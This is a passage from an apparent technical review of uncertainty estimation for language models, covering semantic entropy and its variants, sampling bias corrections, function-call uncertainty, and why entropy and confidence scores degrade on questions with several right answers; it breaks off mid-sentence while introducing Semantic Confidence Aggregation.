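The models in these two studies are obsolete, and later comparisons have been less favorable to semantic entropy. McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 uncertainty scores by how well they identified wrong answers from five small models released in 2024 and 2025. The test covered three datasets, and another language model graded the answers. Both the weighted and count-based forms of semantic entropy ranked between 7th and 11th. Entropy over ungrouped strings, which semantic entropy was designed to improve on, ranked 3rd or 4th.

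This contradicts the 2024 result, where ungrouped entropy trailed semantic entropy by 0.1. The two studies used different models and only partly the same questions, so neither is conclusive. But the large advantage semantic entropy had in 2024 does not hold in every setting.

Asking the model directly has also become more competitive with semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that this method seemed to improve with model size. In the 2026 tests by Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, it reached an AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA with the chat version of Llama-2-13B, against 0.75 for semantic entropy. With the plain version of the smaller Llama-2-7B, asking directly scored 0.72 and semantic entropy scored 0.82.

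The later studies discussed here used only open models with up to 40 billion parameters. This literature has largely not tested how well semantic entropy works on the strongest current systems.

### When grouping goes wrong

Entailment classifiers make more mistakes on strange text. Kuhn and colleagues found that many CoQA answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5 were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. At that temperature, the equivalence judgments were 61% accurate, down from over 92% at lower temperatures.

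McCabe and colleagues checked the grouping on questions with several right answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". A person sorted 100 answers to each question by meaning. When the person found more than one meaning, a newer version of the DeBERTa classifier agreed with the person on 85% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 84%. When the person found only one meaning, DeBERTa separated about one pair in nine. Such errors split answers with the same meaning into extra classes, which raises the entropy.

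Learned judgments of equivalence also need not be transitive, so the entropy can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a classifier accepts "Queen Elizabeth" as equivalent to both "Elizabeth II" and "Elizabeth I", but correctly rejects those two as a match. If "Queen Elizabeth" comes first, the other two join its class and the entropy is zero. If "Elizabeth II" comes first, "Queen Elizabeth" joins its class but "Elizabeth I" starts a new one, and the entropy is 0.64 nats. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged this weakness but saw no noticeable effect in their outputs.

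Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues measured how often this happens. They also tried a stricter algorithm, which looks for chains of entailment that return to their starting point, merges the answers in them step by step, and after each merger keeps only the entailments that the merged answers share. With Llama-2-7B, the stricter algorithm reduced the number of mismatched pairs put into the same class from 0.006 per question, under the greedy algorithm, to 0.002. But it increased the number of matching pairs put into different classes from 0.024 to 0.030. Both errors are rare, since five samples give up to ten pairs per question. For short answers, at least, intransitivity is a much smaller problem than disagreement between the classifier and people.

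Context is harder to handle, because two answers may be equivalent for one purpose and not for another. Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The classifier separated the two because a year does not imply a specific date, and Farquhar and colleagues' method flagged the answer as a likely confabulation. Someone who only wanted the year would have seen no disagreement. Adding the question to the classifier's input doesn't solve this, because the question doesn't indicate how much precision the person needs.

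### Graded similarity

One way around such all-or-nothing decisions is to give up classes altogether. Kernel language entropy, which Alexander Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, works with degrees of similarity between answers. In McCabe and colleagues' description, each pair of answers gets a weight. Every direction adds 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, so weights run from 0 to 2. With W as the table of weights and D as the diagonal matrix of its row sums, one computes

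L = D − W and K = e^(−tL), with t = 0.3,

scales K so that its eigenvalues λ sum to one, and takes the entropy −Σ λ log λ. High weights concentrate the eigenvalues and so lower the entropy.

With only two answers, the calculation is short enough to do by hand, and the results (in nats) show the difference from semantic entropy:

| How the two answers relate | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
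|---|---|---|
| Each implies the other | 0 | 0.54 |
| One implies the other, the reverse is neutral | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Neutral in both directions | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| They contradict each other | 0.69 | 0.69 |

"1998" and "1 October 1998" belong in the second row, so they now count as less of a disagreement than two contradictory dates. Two equivalent answers no longer score zero, but this doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

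McCabe and colleagues ranked kernel language entropy among the top three of their 11 scores, but a method can rank high by winning many comparisons by small margins. In Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues' tests with Falcon-40B, the AUROC of kernel language entropy was at most 0.013 higher than that of semantic entropy on any of the four datasets, and it was slightly lower on one.

### When the sample misses meanings

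Even with perfect grouping, entropy estimated from answer counts is too low on average. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. A set of ten samples misses the rarer answer 35% of the time, and the estimated entropy is then zero. Sets that overrepresent the rarer answer give too high an estimate, but not by enough to compensate. Averaged over all possible sets of ten, the estimate is 0.27 nats, compared with a true value of 0.33.

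The bias grows with the number of meanings. McCabe and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With as few as five meanings, the rarest is expected to appear less than once in ten samples. To measure the bias on real models, they used the semantic entropy of 100 samples as an estimate of the true value. Smaller samples gave lower values on average. Weighting by likelihood did not help, because it also covers only the meanings in the sample.

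Their repair comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in an area from the ones they have caught. If many species turn up exactly once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. For n samples with k distinct meanings, f of which appear once, the Good–Turing estimate of the total number of meanings is

S = kn / (n − f).

Ten answers to the headache question might split 6, 3 and 1. Then k = 3 and f = 1, so S = 30/9, or about 3.3 meanings. If all ten answers differ, the formula divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore also estimate a fractional number of meanings from the entailment probabilities between answers, and use the larger of the two estimates.

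To correct the entropy, they multiply each share p by C = k/S and divide each term by the chance that a meaning with this reduced share would appear in the sample at all:

H = −Σ Cp log(Cp) / [1 − (1 − Cp)ⁿ].

With the Good–Turing estimate alone, C is 0.9 for the 6, 3 and 1 split, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. Most of the increase comes from the meaning that appeared only once.

The correction lowered the mean squared error for all five models on all four datasets tested. With Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 0.68 to 0.45 on HotpotQA, where each question has one right answer, and from 1.68 to 0.80 on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with up to 15 reference answers per question. The correction can greatly overestimate the number of meanings if a very rare one happens to appear among the first few samples, as happened on three questions with Gemma-3-12B.

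The corrected entropy ranked 4th or 5th at detecting wrong answers, ahead of the uncorrected versions. The estimated number of meanings, used alone, ranked between 1st and 4th. More accurate estimates of semantic entropy therefore help, but semantic entropy may not be the best quantity to estimate for catching errors.

### Probability that the sample leaves out

When token probabilities are available, the probability of everything unobserved is one minus the total probability of the distinct strings in the sample. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, point out that this works only if each string's probability includes the token that marks the end of the answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with "vatican" with probability 0.8, then stops with probability 0.6 or continues with "city"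 with probability 0.4. "Vatican" as a complete answer has probability 0.48 and "vatican city" has 0.32, which leaves 0.2 unobserved. Without the end token, "vatican" would count as 0.8, which already includes the longer answer, so adding the two would give a total above one.

They tested the unobserved probability as an uncertainty score with Falcon-40B on 500 TriviaQA questions. It performed about as well as entropy over strings, even with a single sample. A version with length adjustment and no end token performed worst, and got worse as the number of samples grew.

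On its own, this score ignores whether the observed answers agree. Evidential semantic entropy, a 2026 method by Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, accounts for both agreement and missing probability. In the coronation example, the five strings have a total probability of 0.8. Semantic entropy divides each string's probability by this total, so halving all five probabilities would leave the entropy at 1.07 nats. The new method skips this division. It assigns the missing probability to the set of all possible answers, including a catch-all "other", and then splits it equally among them. It also splits the probability of vague answers, so half the probability of "queen elizabeth" goes to Elizabeth II and half to any other Queen Elizabeth. The resulting entropy is 1.27 nats with the original probabilities and 1.52 nats when they are halved, which leaves 0.6 of the probability unobserved.

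The researchers compared the methods in 40 experiments, with ten models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and four datasets, taking five short answers per question. These are the AUROC figures for the instruction-tuned Falcon-40B:

| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | SVAMP | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, likelihood-weighted | 0.727 | 0.774 | 0.840 | 0.786 |
| Semantic entropy, count-based | 0.723 | 0.765 | 0.825 | 0.795 |
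| Kernel language entropy | 0.740 | 0.773 | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Unobserved probability alone | 0.673 | 0.757 | 0.845 | 0.725 |
| Evidential semantic entropy | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.850 | 0.804 |

Each figure has a margin of error of 0.02 to 0.03, which is larger than most of the differences in the table. Over all 40 experiments, however, evidential semantic entropy won significantly more often than it lost against every other method. Among instruction-tuned models alone, its lead over kernel language entropy was not significant. The method requires token probabilities, and it requires short answers because any particular long answer is so improbable that nearly all the probability would count as unobserved.

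### Steering the samples

One can also search for missed meanings instead of correcting for them. Aichberger and colleagues start from one answer and look for the token whose replacement would most change its meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the meaning, while replacing "proposed" with "introduced" makes no important difference. Their program scores each possible replacement by how much the original token contributes to the meaning, how strongly the new token would push an entailment classifier towards "contradiction", and how probable the new token is under the language model. It makes the highest-scoring replacement, discards the rest of the sentence and has the model generate a new ending.

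Answers produced this way are no longer ordinary draws from the model, and counting them equally would exaggerate the rare meanings. The researchers therefore weight each one by the probability of the token they inserted, so an answer that begins with a forced token of probability 0.05 counts for only 0.05. (Statisticians call this importance sampling.)

On CoQA, ten steered answers contained 74% more distinct meanings than ten ordinary samples, but the AUROC with OPT-30B rose only from 0.767 to 0.768. It rose from 0.831 to 0.840 on TriviaQA and from 0.864 to 0.927 on TruthfulQA. On CoQA and TriviaQA, correcting the 2023 formula had improved AUROC more than steering did. Steering also reduced computation by between 15% and 33%, because the program reuses the part of the answer before the replacement.

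Other ways of generating text also affect the variety of meanings. Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, tested a method that starts separate answers from several likely first tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, it produced more varied meanings but lower entropy over strings. Because the method forces each answer's first token, the answers' shares do not estimate the model's answer distribution unless the answers are weighted.

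### Exact matching for function calls

Some outputs are structured enough that judging whether they mean the same thing doesn't require a learned model. Language models increasingly act by writing function calls, short pieces of code that make another program do something, such as transfer money. A mistake may be impossible to undo, so a measure of uncertainty is most useful before the call runs. A program can establish with certainty that the calls transfer(amount=50, to="Ana") and transfer(to='Ana', amount=50) do the same thing.

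Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, found that the usual entailment classifier grouped function calls badly, and that checking whether two strings were identical worked much better. They then parsed each call into a syntax tree, which represents its structure without spacing, quotation style or the order of named arguments. Two calls belong to the same class if their trees match.

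The tests covered eight models with up to 12 billion parameters and sampled ten calls per request. Across four kinds of task combined, matching trees raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.72 to 0.74. But adding up the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in a single greedy answer reached 0.76 with about a tenth of the computation.

The likely reason is that the samples hardly differ. The average token in a function call had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions. A model may give a wrong argument a slightly lower probability and still produce it in all ten samples. The entropy over classes is then zero, but the probability of the single answer still reflects the model's uncertainty. Raising the temperature to 1.5 or taking 30 samples closed the gap on requests that the available functions could satisfy, but not when the test also included requests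 they could not satisfy.

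## Why entropy misleads when several answers are right

People mostly use semantic entropy to judge how much a model knows. Tomov and colleagues proved that entropy is a reasonable guide to knowledge if every question has a single right answer, but that this no longer holds if questions may have several. They also tested semantic entropy and six other methods on about 3,000 questions with several right answers. All seven methods did worse on these questions than on ordinary trivia. The theory is simple and hard to dispute, but the test depends on a debatable choice of the true distribution p\*.

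### One right answer

Tomov and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by the divergence KL(p\*‖p). If only one answer is right, p\* gives it a probability of 1, and the divergence reduces to

KL(p\*‖p) = −log p(right answer).

A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.11 nats, and one that gives it a probability of 0.1 has 2.30 nats. If the remaining probability goes to one other answer, the entropy is 0.33 nats in both cases, so entropy cannot distinguish them. Two inequalities still relate entropy to epistemic uncertainty.

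The inequality for high entropy holds without exception. If the entropy is high, no class can have much probability, and that includes the right one. With three classes, an entropy of at least 0.95 nats leaves at most 0.6 for any class (the extreme case is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2). The epistemic uncertainty is then at least −log 0.6, or 0.51 nats, whichever class is right. In general, if α is the largest probability that a class can have when the entropy is δ or more, then

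KL(p\*‖p) ≥ −log α.

The bound weakens as the number of classes grows. With ten classes, one class can have a probability of 0.80 at the same entropy, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.23 nats.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, since a model may be sure of a wrong answer, as Falcon-40B was about the creator of Sergeant Cuff. But a model that is accurate overall can't make many such mistakes. If the entropy is at most 0.325 nats, the top class has a probability of at least 0.9. If that class is right, the epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.11 nats. If it is wrong, the right class has a probability of at most 0.1, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 2.30 nats.

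Let L be the model's average loss, which is the mean of −log p(right answer) over all questions. Suppose L is 0.3 nats and 80% of the questions have low entropy. Each confident mistake contributes at least 2.30 nats, so confident mistakes can make up at most 0.3/2.30, or 13%, of all questions. That is 16% of the low-entropy ones, and the model must be right on the other 84%. With γ as the smallest probability that the top class can have at an entropy of δ or less (where δ is at most log 2), the general statement is

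P(KL(p\*‖p) ≤ −log γ | H(p) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / [−log(1 − γ) × P(H(p) ≤ δ)].

If only 10% of the questions had low entropy, the right-hand side would be negative, so the bound would be useless. The bound also applies to a whole set of questions, so it can't show whether the model is right on any particular one.

Both results also hold for ensembles. Disagreement is the entropy of the models' average distribution minus the average of their individual entropies, so it can't exceed the entropy of the average distribution. Strong disagreement therefore implies high entropy, and the first inequality applies. If the models are accurate, each puts nearly all its probability on the right answer, so its own entropy is near zero. Disagreement then nearly equals the entropy of the average distribution, and low disagreement usually means low epistemic uncertainty.

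### Several right answers

All of this relies on p\* putting its whole weight on one class. Without that condition, the same entropy can go with a perfect model or a badly wrong one, as two distributions over three classes show:

| Model's distribution p | Entropy of p | True distribution p\* | KL(p\*‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.10 |
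| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.98 |

Tomov and colleagues prove that no other score computed from p alone would do better. For any p over K classes, the divergence is zero if p\* = p. It is at least log K if p\* puts all its probability on the class that the model considers least likely, because the K probabilities in p sum to one and the smallest is therefore at most 1/K. Any score computed from p alone, including entropy and the probability of the top class, has the same value in both cases. Sampling more answers wouldn't help, because it only gives a better estimate of p.

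The second p\* in this proof describes a single-answer question, so the obstacle is that nobody knows how spread out p\* is, not the spread itself. If p\* were known to be uniform over K known classes, the divergence could be calculated exactly from p as −log K minus the average of log p(c) over the classes. Low entropy would then be a bad sign. If three answers are equally weighted, a model that gives one of them 98% of the time and the other two 1% each is 1.98 nats from the truth.

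The result also describes the worst case. For any given score, some p\* makes it fail, but the result doesn't establish how often this happens with real questions. It applies only to scores computed from p. The wording of the question, the model's internal state and its response to an earlier answer all contain information that p does not.

Ensembles fail for a similar reason. Suppose three models are each certain of a different answer. Their disagreement is log 3, the maximum for three classes, and their average prediction is uniform. If p\* is also uniform, the average is exactly right. Each model is still infinitely far from p\*, so the disagreement reflects a fault in the individual models but not in the ensemble's prediction. Conversely, three models that all assign probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to the same three answers have no disagreement, however far they are from p\*. Young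 (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that ensemble disagreement tracks the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty, and can vanish while epistemic uncertainty remains.

### Estimating the true distribution

To find out how much this matters in practice, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p\*. They built two datasets. MAQA\* has 468 questions from MAQA, where each question comes with a list of right answers. AmbigQA\* has 2,553 from AmbigQA, a collection of real questions with more than one plausible answer. They constructed p\* in four steps:

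1. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each question to ask for one answer. "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"
2. GPT-4.1 mini also picked a keyword from the question. A search program then looked through 65 million short passages of English Wikipedia for those that contained both the keyword and a listed answer.
3. Gemma 3 12B checked up to 1,000 passages per answer to see whether they stated the fact. For a question about who founded Apple, a passage that only calls Steve Jobs its CEO doesn't count.
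4. Each answer's share of the confirmed passages became its probability in p\*. The researchers dropped any question with a listed answer that had no passages.

For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so p\* is about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.28. For a request to name a princess in *Frozen*, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so p\* is about 0.67 and 0.33. The average entropy of p\* is 1.11 nats in MAQA\* and 0.64 nats in AmbigQA\*.

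The two datasets contain somewhat different kinds of ambiguity. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) quotes an AmbigQA question about the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust. The answer is granite for the continents and mafic rock for the ocean floor, so asking which one the person meant would resolve the ambiguity. The fire triangle question would still have several right answers after any clarification, because the triangle has several components.

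### What the test found

The researchers tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, all small models from 2024 and 2025. They sampled 30 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and computed KL(p\*‖p). They assigned a probability of 0.01 to any right answer that never appeared in the sample, because zero would make the divergence infinite.

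They then calculated a concordance score for each method, which is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher divergence. As with AUROC, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but concordance doesn't require sorting answers into right and wrong. The table gives the range over the six models.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
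| Semantic entropy | 0.73 to 0.91 | 0.52 to 0.59 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest string | 0.69 to 0.79 | 0.49 to 0.56 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| SAR, which weights tokens and answers by relevance | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| Iterative prompting, which adds an earlier answer to the prompt | 0.69 to 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.58 to 0.60 |
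| Linear probe of hidden states | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
| Neural-network probe of hidden states | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.61 to 0.62 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the results on ambiguous questions as close to random. That is fair for MAQA\*, but a score of 0.67 on AmbigQA\* is weak rather than random. Many AmbigQA\* questions have one dominant answer in p\*, which makes them nearly single-answer questions. In *MAQA* (2024), the study that introduced the original dataset, uncertainty scores also degraded more on the study's own questions than on AmbigQA's. TriviaQA is an imperfect comparison too, since Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of its questions are ambiguous.

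The methods did steadily worse as the entropy of p\* increased, and several of them scored below 0.5 on the most ambiguous questions. On those questions, higher entropy in the model's answers went with a *smaller* gap between p and p\*. The case of a uniform p\* predicts this, because the more such a model varies its answers, the closer it is to the truth. A user who doesn't know how ambiguous a question is therefore can't tell whether high entropy means a large gap or a small one.

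The contrast was sharper in larger models. Across four versions of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. According to the researchers, a small model often doesn't know any of the right answers and produces arbitrary ones, so its entropy and its divergence are both high. A larger model knows more of the answers, and the remaining variation in its responses is a weak indicator of what it doesn't know.

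The hidden-state probes also did poorly, although the impossibility proof doesn't cover them. A hidden state is the set of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. The researchers recorded these numbers for the last token of the question, before the model began to answer, and trained two probes, a linear formula and a small neural network, to predict the divergence from them. On MAQA\*, the linear probe beat semantic entropy for all six models, but never by more than 0.07. Each probe learned from only about 312 MAQA\* questions, because the researchers held out a third of the dataset each time, so a larger dataset might give better results.

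There is some evidence that hidden states contain information about ambiguity that the answers don't. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to identify ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy. But hidden states had no advantage on TriviaQA, where another language model had supplied the ambiguity labels.

Instruction tuning also made entropy less useful, because the tuned models gave the same answer in nearly every sample for most questions, including those with several right answers. Entropy was then close to zero for most questions, which made them hard to rank by entropy and also hurt performance on TriviaQA. For Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy scored 0.91 with the base version and 0.76 with the tuned one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports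 a more extreme case, in which a model told to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5 gave the same number in 94% of 200 calls.

Current models still tend to favor one answer when several are right. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one member of each of 95 categories, and also to pick any word. When asked for a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak."

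### Is corpus frequency the right target?

These results measure distance from shares counted in Wikipedia. But a request to name one component of the fire triangle has no random outcome for p\* to describe, because heat, fuel and oxygen are always correct answers. *Why Don't You Know?* makes this point about its own "name one" questions, where any valid response is as good as another and a model can give it with confidence.

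The choice of target has large consequences. With the fire-triangle counts and a probability of 0.01 for missing answers, four imaginary models would have these divergences:

| Model's behavior | Wrong answers | KL(p\*‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| Names each component a third of the time | 0% | 0.01 |
| Names each component a sixth of the time, otherwise errs | 50% | 0.70 |
| Always says oxygen | 0% | 2.20 |
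| Never names a component | 100% | 3.51 |

A model that is wrong half the time is much closer to p\* than one that is always right. This ranking is backwards for someone who needs one correct component. The divergence also doesn't reliably measure what a model knows. A model that always says "oxygen" may know the other two components, just as the models that say "oak" can surely name other trees.

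Tomov and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that an ideal model with unlimited data should have no epistemic uncertainty and would reproduce the distribution in its training text, so p\* has to come from that text. They also point to evidence that frequency affects what models learn. In their own data, models were closer to p\* on questions whose facts appeared more often. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models answer questions about frequently mentioned entities more accurately. Earlier work they cite found that models' answer probabilities correlate with how often facts co-occur in the training text.

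Most of this evidence shows that frequency predicts accuracy, which is weaker than the claim that answer shares should match frequencies. The learning argument also has a gap, because a Wikipedia passage that lists heat, fuel and oxygen adds one to each count but doesn't show how people answer when asked for only one. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these co-occurrence shares with unlimited data. Instruction tuning also deliberately moves a model away from its original training text, so the argument applies less well to the half of the tested models that were instruction-tuned.

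Real models may remain far from this limit on ambiguous questions. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) analyzed a simplified output layer trained to learn k equally likely next tokens. Late in training, the remaining divergence is roughly proportional to k, so it is about ten times as large with ten possible tokens as with one. They observed the same tendency in language models trained on real text.

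Parikh's results are direct evidence that models don't choose answers in proportion to word frequency. The models' favorite answer had the highest word frequency of all their answers in only 14 of 96 categories. The favorite made up 63% of answers on average, compared with the 12% expected from word frequency alone. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models gave it in only 4 of 828 answers when asked for a vegetable. Frequency still had some influence, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 between how common a word was and how often the models gave it. Parikh counted single words rather than statements of facts, so this isn't an exact test of the method behind MAQA\*.

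Tomov and colleagues also tested whether their counts were reliable. They repeated the counts in two other collections of text, RedPajama and the Pile, though without checking that each passage stated the fact. The distributions were similar, and semantic entropy with Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.53 and 0.55 on MAQA\* and between 0.60 and 0.66 on AmbigQA\*, whichever collection they used. Because many counts were small, they also averaged over the values of p\* that were plausible given the counts. This reduced semantic entropy's score from 0.55 to 0.50 on MAQA\* and from 0.66 to 0.56 on AmbigQA\*. Noisy counts therefore don't seem to explain the poor results, but all these checks assume that frequency in text is the right thing to count.

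*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses a different target, based on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where p\* is the share of 100 people who gave each answer. This target suits a model meant to imitate people, but popularity, like frequency, doesn't measure correctness. Current models would probably be far from this target too, since Parikh found their answers more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories.

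*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated events, so p\* can be calculated from the simulation's rules instead of estimated. In one simulation, the model reads a short memo about a paper submitted for peer review and gives the probability that the paper will be accepted. The memo leaves out some of the factors that decide the outcome. For one memo, the true probability is 0.860. Because p\* is known, KL(p\*‖p) has an undisputed meaning. But the uncertainty here is about which of two exclusive outcomes will occur, so the simulation doesn't provide a p\* for questions that have several right answers at once.

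Uncertainty scores can also be evaluated without p\*, by counting any valid answer as right. *Why Don't You Know?* did this with 539 questions built from MAQA, each in two versions. One asks for any of the valid answers, and the other adds enough detail to leave only one. The study measured how well an uncertainty score picks out wrong answers to discard, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer versions and 0.429 on the multi-answer versions. All 16 methods scored lower on the multi-answer versions, but all stayed well above zero. Three of the five models were the instruction-tuned ones that Tomov and colleagues had tested on MAQA\*, where semantic entropy was barely better than chance. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that entropy still helps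 catch wrong answers even where it hardly tracks the distance from corpus shares.

Knowing whether a question is ambiguous should make entropy more useful, since the impossibility proof depends on not knowing this. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested the idea with Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, again accepting any reference answer. They trained a small network to predict errors from semantic entropy, and it scored 0.421 on a similar scale. Using separate networks for ambiguous and unambiguous questions raised the score to 0.471 with the true labels, and to 0.513 when another network estimated the ambiguity from the same entropy score. Estimated labels shouldn't work better than true ones, so part of that gain probably comes from the extra trained network rather than from information about ambiguity.

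## Confidence in one answer when other answers are also right

Someone who asks a model for one headache drug needs the answer's inclusion probability, which is the chance that it is among the right answers, to judge whether the drug is acceptable. The distance between p and p\* doesn't measure this.

Most methods give lower confidence in a model's answer when the question has more right answers. Confidence should instead rise, or at least not fall, because the model has more ways to be right.

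### Confidence as the number of right answers grows

Wang and colleagues measured this with MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 questions about awards, political offices, regions, rivers, languages and types of number. Each question has exactly 1, 2, 4 or 6 right answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds right answers without changing the rest of the wording. Most of the answers come from Wikidata, a public database, and annotators checked them for errors and omissions, because a model would lose credit for a right answer missing from the list.

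The researchers tested 15 confidence methods on nine models from 2024. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-70B, whose accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one right answer to 61.7% on questions with six. The last two columns give the AUROC on single-answer questions and on all four question types mixed together.

| Method | Confidence, one right answer | Confidence, six right answers | AUROC, one right answer | AUROC, mixed |
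|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 20 samples that agree | 51.3% | 35.9% | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Semantic entropy, converted to e^(−H) | 60.8% | 45.2% | 0.789 | 0.725 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 77.6% | 71.0% | 0.809 | 0.738 |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 94.8% | 92.3% | 0.584 | 0.558 |
| Highest confidence in a list of the top k answers | 81.9% | 56.9% | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| Asking for a confidence afterwards | 63.6% | 54.4% | 0.665 | 0.639 |
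| Asking afterwards whether the answer is true, with other candidates shown | 88.1% | 87.8% | 0.760 | 0.711 |

When questions had one right answer, the share of agreeing samples was close to the accuracy, but when they had six, it was 26 points too low. A model that knew all six answers and chose evenly among them would always be right, yet its confidence would be 1/6, or 17%. Semantic entropy would give the same 17%, because the entropy of six equally likely answers is log 6, and e^(−log 6) is 1/6.

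Asking for the top k answers led to the largest fall, of 25 points. The model probably divided its confidence among the answers as if only one could be right. (Researchers have also trained models to state several confidences, which may change this habit.)

Confidence based on a single answer's token probabilities also fell, because the model spreads probability across several first tokens when an answer can correctly begin in several ways. In Wang and colleagues' example, an answer naming a winner of the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics could begin with Martin (Perl) or Frederick (Reines). The average entropy of the 20 most likely first tokens rose from 1.22 for questions with one right answer to 1.68 for questions with six.

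Mixing the question types lowered the AUROC because confidence and accuracy moved in opposite directions. A right answer to a question with six correct answers can get lower confidence than a wrong answer to a question with only one. For the top-k method, the AUROC fell slightly below chance.

### Why larger models lose more confidence

In every model family tested, confidence fell more for the larger models. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, the share of agreeing samples fell by 15.4 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 5.6 for the 8B version, and by 17.5 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini.

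Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much the models know. A small model may know only one of six prizewinners and keep naming that person, while a large model knows several and alternates among them. To test this, they counted the semantic classes to which each model gave more than a minimal probability. Larger models had more such classes, and the difference grew with the number of right answers.

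The researchers also report that confidence tends to be lower on questions where a model has more of these classes. This is weaker evidence, because spreading the same samples over more classes reduces agreement almost by definition. The correlation also varies a lot between models: with six right answers, it was −0.68 for GPT-4o, −0.06 for Llama-3.1-70B and +0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The drop depends on models alternating among the correct answers they can produce. A model that outputs "oak" nearly every time someone asks for a tree, as most did in Parikh's census, would show little drop.

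### Judging an answer after it is given

Another approach is to show the model its own answer in a second request, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of "True" as the confidence. Checking whether Martin Perl won the prize doesn't require choosing between him and Frederick Reines, so the number of other right answers should matter less. When the request also listed other candidates, Llama-3.1-70B's confidence stayed between 87% and 88% regardless of how many right answers the question had.

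But accuracy rose by nearly 14 points over the same range, and well-calibrated confidence would have risen with it. GPT-4o came closer to this when the request listed no other candidates, with its confidence rising from 64% to 70%.

Having a model judge its own answer afterwards was also worse, for most models, than agreement between samples at separating right from wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-70B, the best version of this method had an AUROC of 0.711 on the mixed questions, compared with 0.753 for agreement between samples. A likely reason is that a model that is confident in a wrong answer will often rate it as true when asked. For Qwen2.5-32B, however, asking whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.770, the highest of any method.

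The steadiness doesn't hold everywhere either. *Why Don't You Know?* tested 16 methods, including a two-step one in which the model answers and then states its confidence. On single-answer questions, this method ranked second with a score of 0.611, where 0 means discarding answers at random and 1 means discarding wrong answers perfectly. On the multi-answer versions, it scored 0.262, the lowest of any method.

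### Adding up the probabilities

Wang and colleagues propose a repair called Semantic Confidence Aggregation. Instead of scoring one answer, it adds up the probabilities of all the answers that the model considers likely. For each semantic class C, one computes

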